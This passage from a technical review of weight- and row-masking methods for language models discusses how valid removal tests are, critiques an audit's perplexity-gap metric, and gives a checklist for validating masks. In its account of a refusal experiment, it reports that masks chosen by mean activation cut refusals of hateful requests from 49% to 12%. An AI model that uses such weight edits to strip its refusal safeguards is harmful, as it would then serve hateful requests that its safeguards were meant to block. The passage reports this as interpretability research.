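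### Testing a model in a state it never trained in

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that a removal test is valid only if the model encountered the altered states during training. Otherwise, the result partly reflects how the model reacts to unfamiliar activations. The paper covers removing input tokens and editing concepts, and it solves the problem by training the model with masked inputs. Ordinary language models are never trained with rows of weights missing, so row masks fail this condition.

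Ahmad and colleagues show why zeroing even a single neuron can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 6 for the matching false one. The neutral value is 5, so each statement's activation is 1 away from it. Zero is 5 away, on the same side as the true statement. Zeroing the neuron therefore signals "true" five times as strongly as normal instead of removing the neuron's information.

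This objection applies to conclusions about what the rows did in the intact model, but it hardly matters for compression. Someone who masks rows to shrink a model will use the masked model, so if it performs badly, the mask is bad whatever the cause.

#### The audit's reply

Eswar and colleagues rely mainly on subtracting the LeRF perplexity from the MoRF perplexity to cancel the general shock of masking. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a shock that adds the same amount to both losses doesn't cancel. If the two runs have losses of 3 and 5, their perplexities are about 20 and 148, and the gap is about 128. If a shock adds 2 to both losses, the perplexities become about 148 and 1,097, and the gap grows to about 948, while the difference in loss stays at 2.

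They also point out that random rankings have a gap near zero or below. But this would be true with or without a shock, so it isn't evidence that the shock is equally large for the rows LRP ranks lowest and highest.

The controls in the refusal experiment are more convincing. Masking random rows from the same layers didn't install refusal, so a general disturbance at those depths isn't enough. Masks chosen by mean activation had the opposite effect, lowering refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. But masking the same number of rows may not disturb the model by the same amount, so random rows with outputs of similar size to those of the selected rows would be a fairer control.

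Eswar and colleagues argue that the edited models keep their abilities and so can't simply be broken, but the models lose maths ability, which weakens this argument.

The reply shows that the choice of rows to mask clearly affects refusal, even when the number masked in each layer stays the same. It doesn't show that the effect of masking a row equals the row's role in the intact model.

### Checking a mask

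These results justify several checks before relying on a mask:

- Test several masking rates, because performance can hold steady and then collapse.
- Score the components on separate sets of texts and compare the damage that the resulting masks do, as well as their overlap. Add texts until the damage stops changing.
- Compare the mask with random masks that take the same number of components from each layer, and use more than a few of them. When Mishra removed three random early heads from a 7-billion-parameter model, one at a time, two hardly mattered and the third cost 45 points of accuracy.
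- Remove whole groups from different parts of the ranking and compare each group's effect with the sum of its scores. A large difference means that the components interact, and that scoring again after each round of masking may help.
- Give competing masks the same number of components.
- Repeat the test with mean replacement if the aim is to learn what the components do in the intact model.
- Measure performance on texts and tasks that played no part in the scoring or the choice of settings. Include a task that needs several steps of reasoning, and run it on the model that will actually be used, since a smaller one may compensate for more of the damage.
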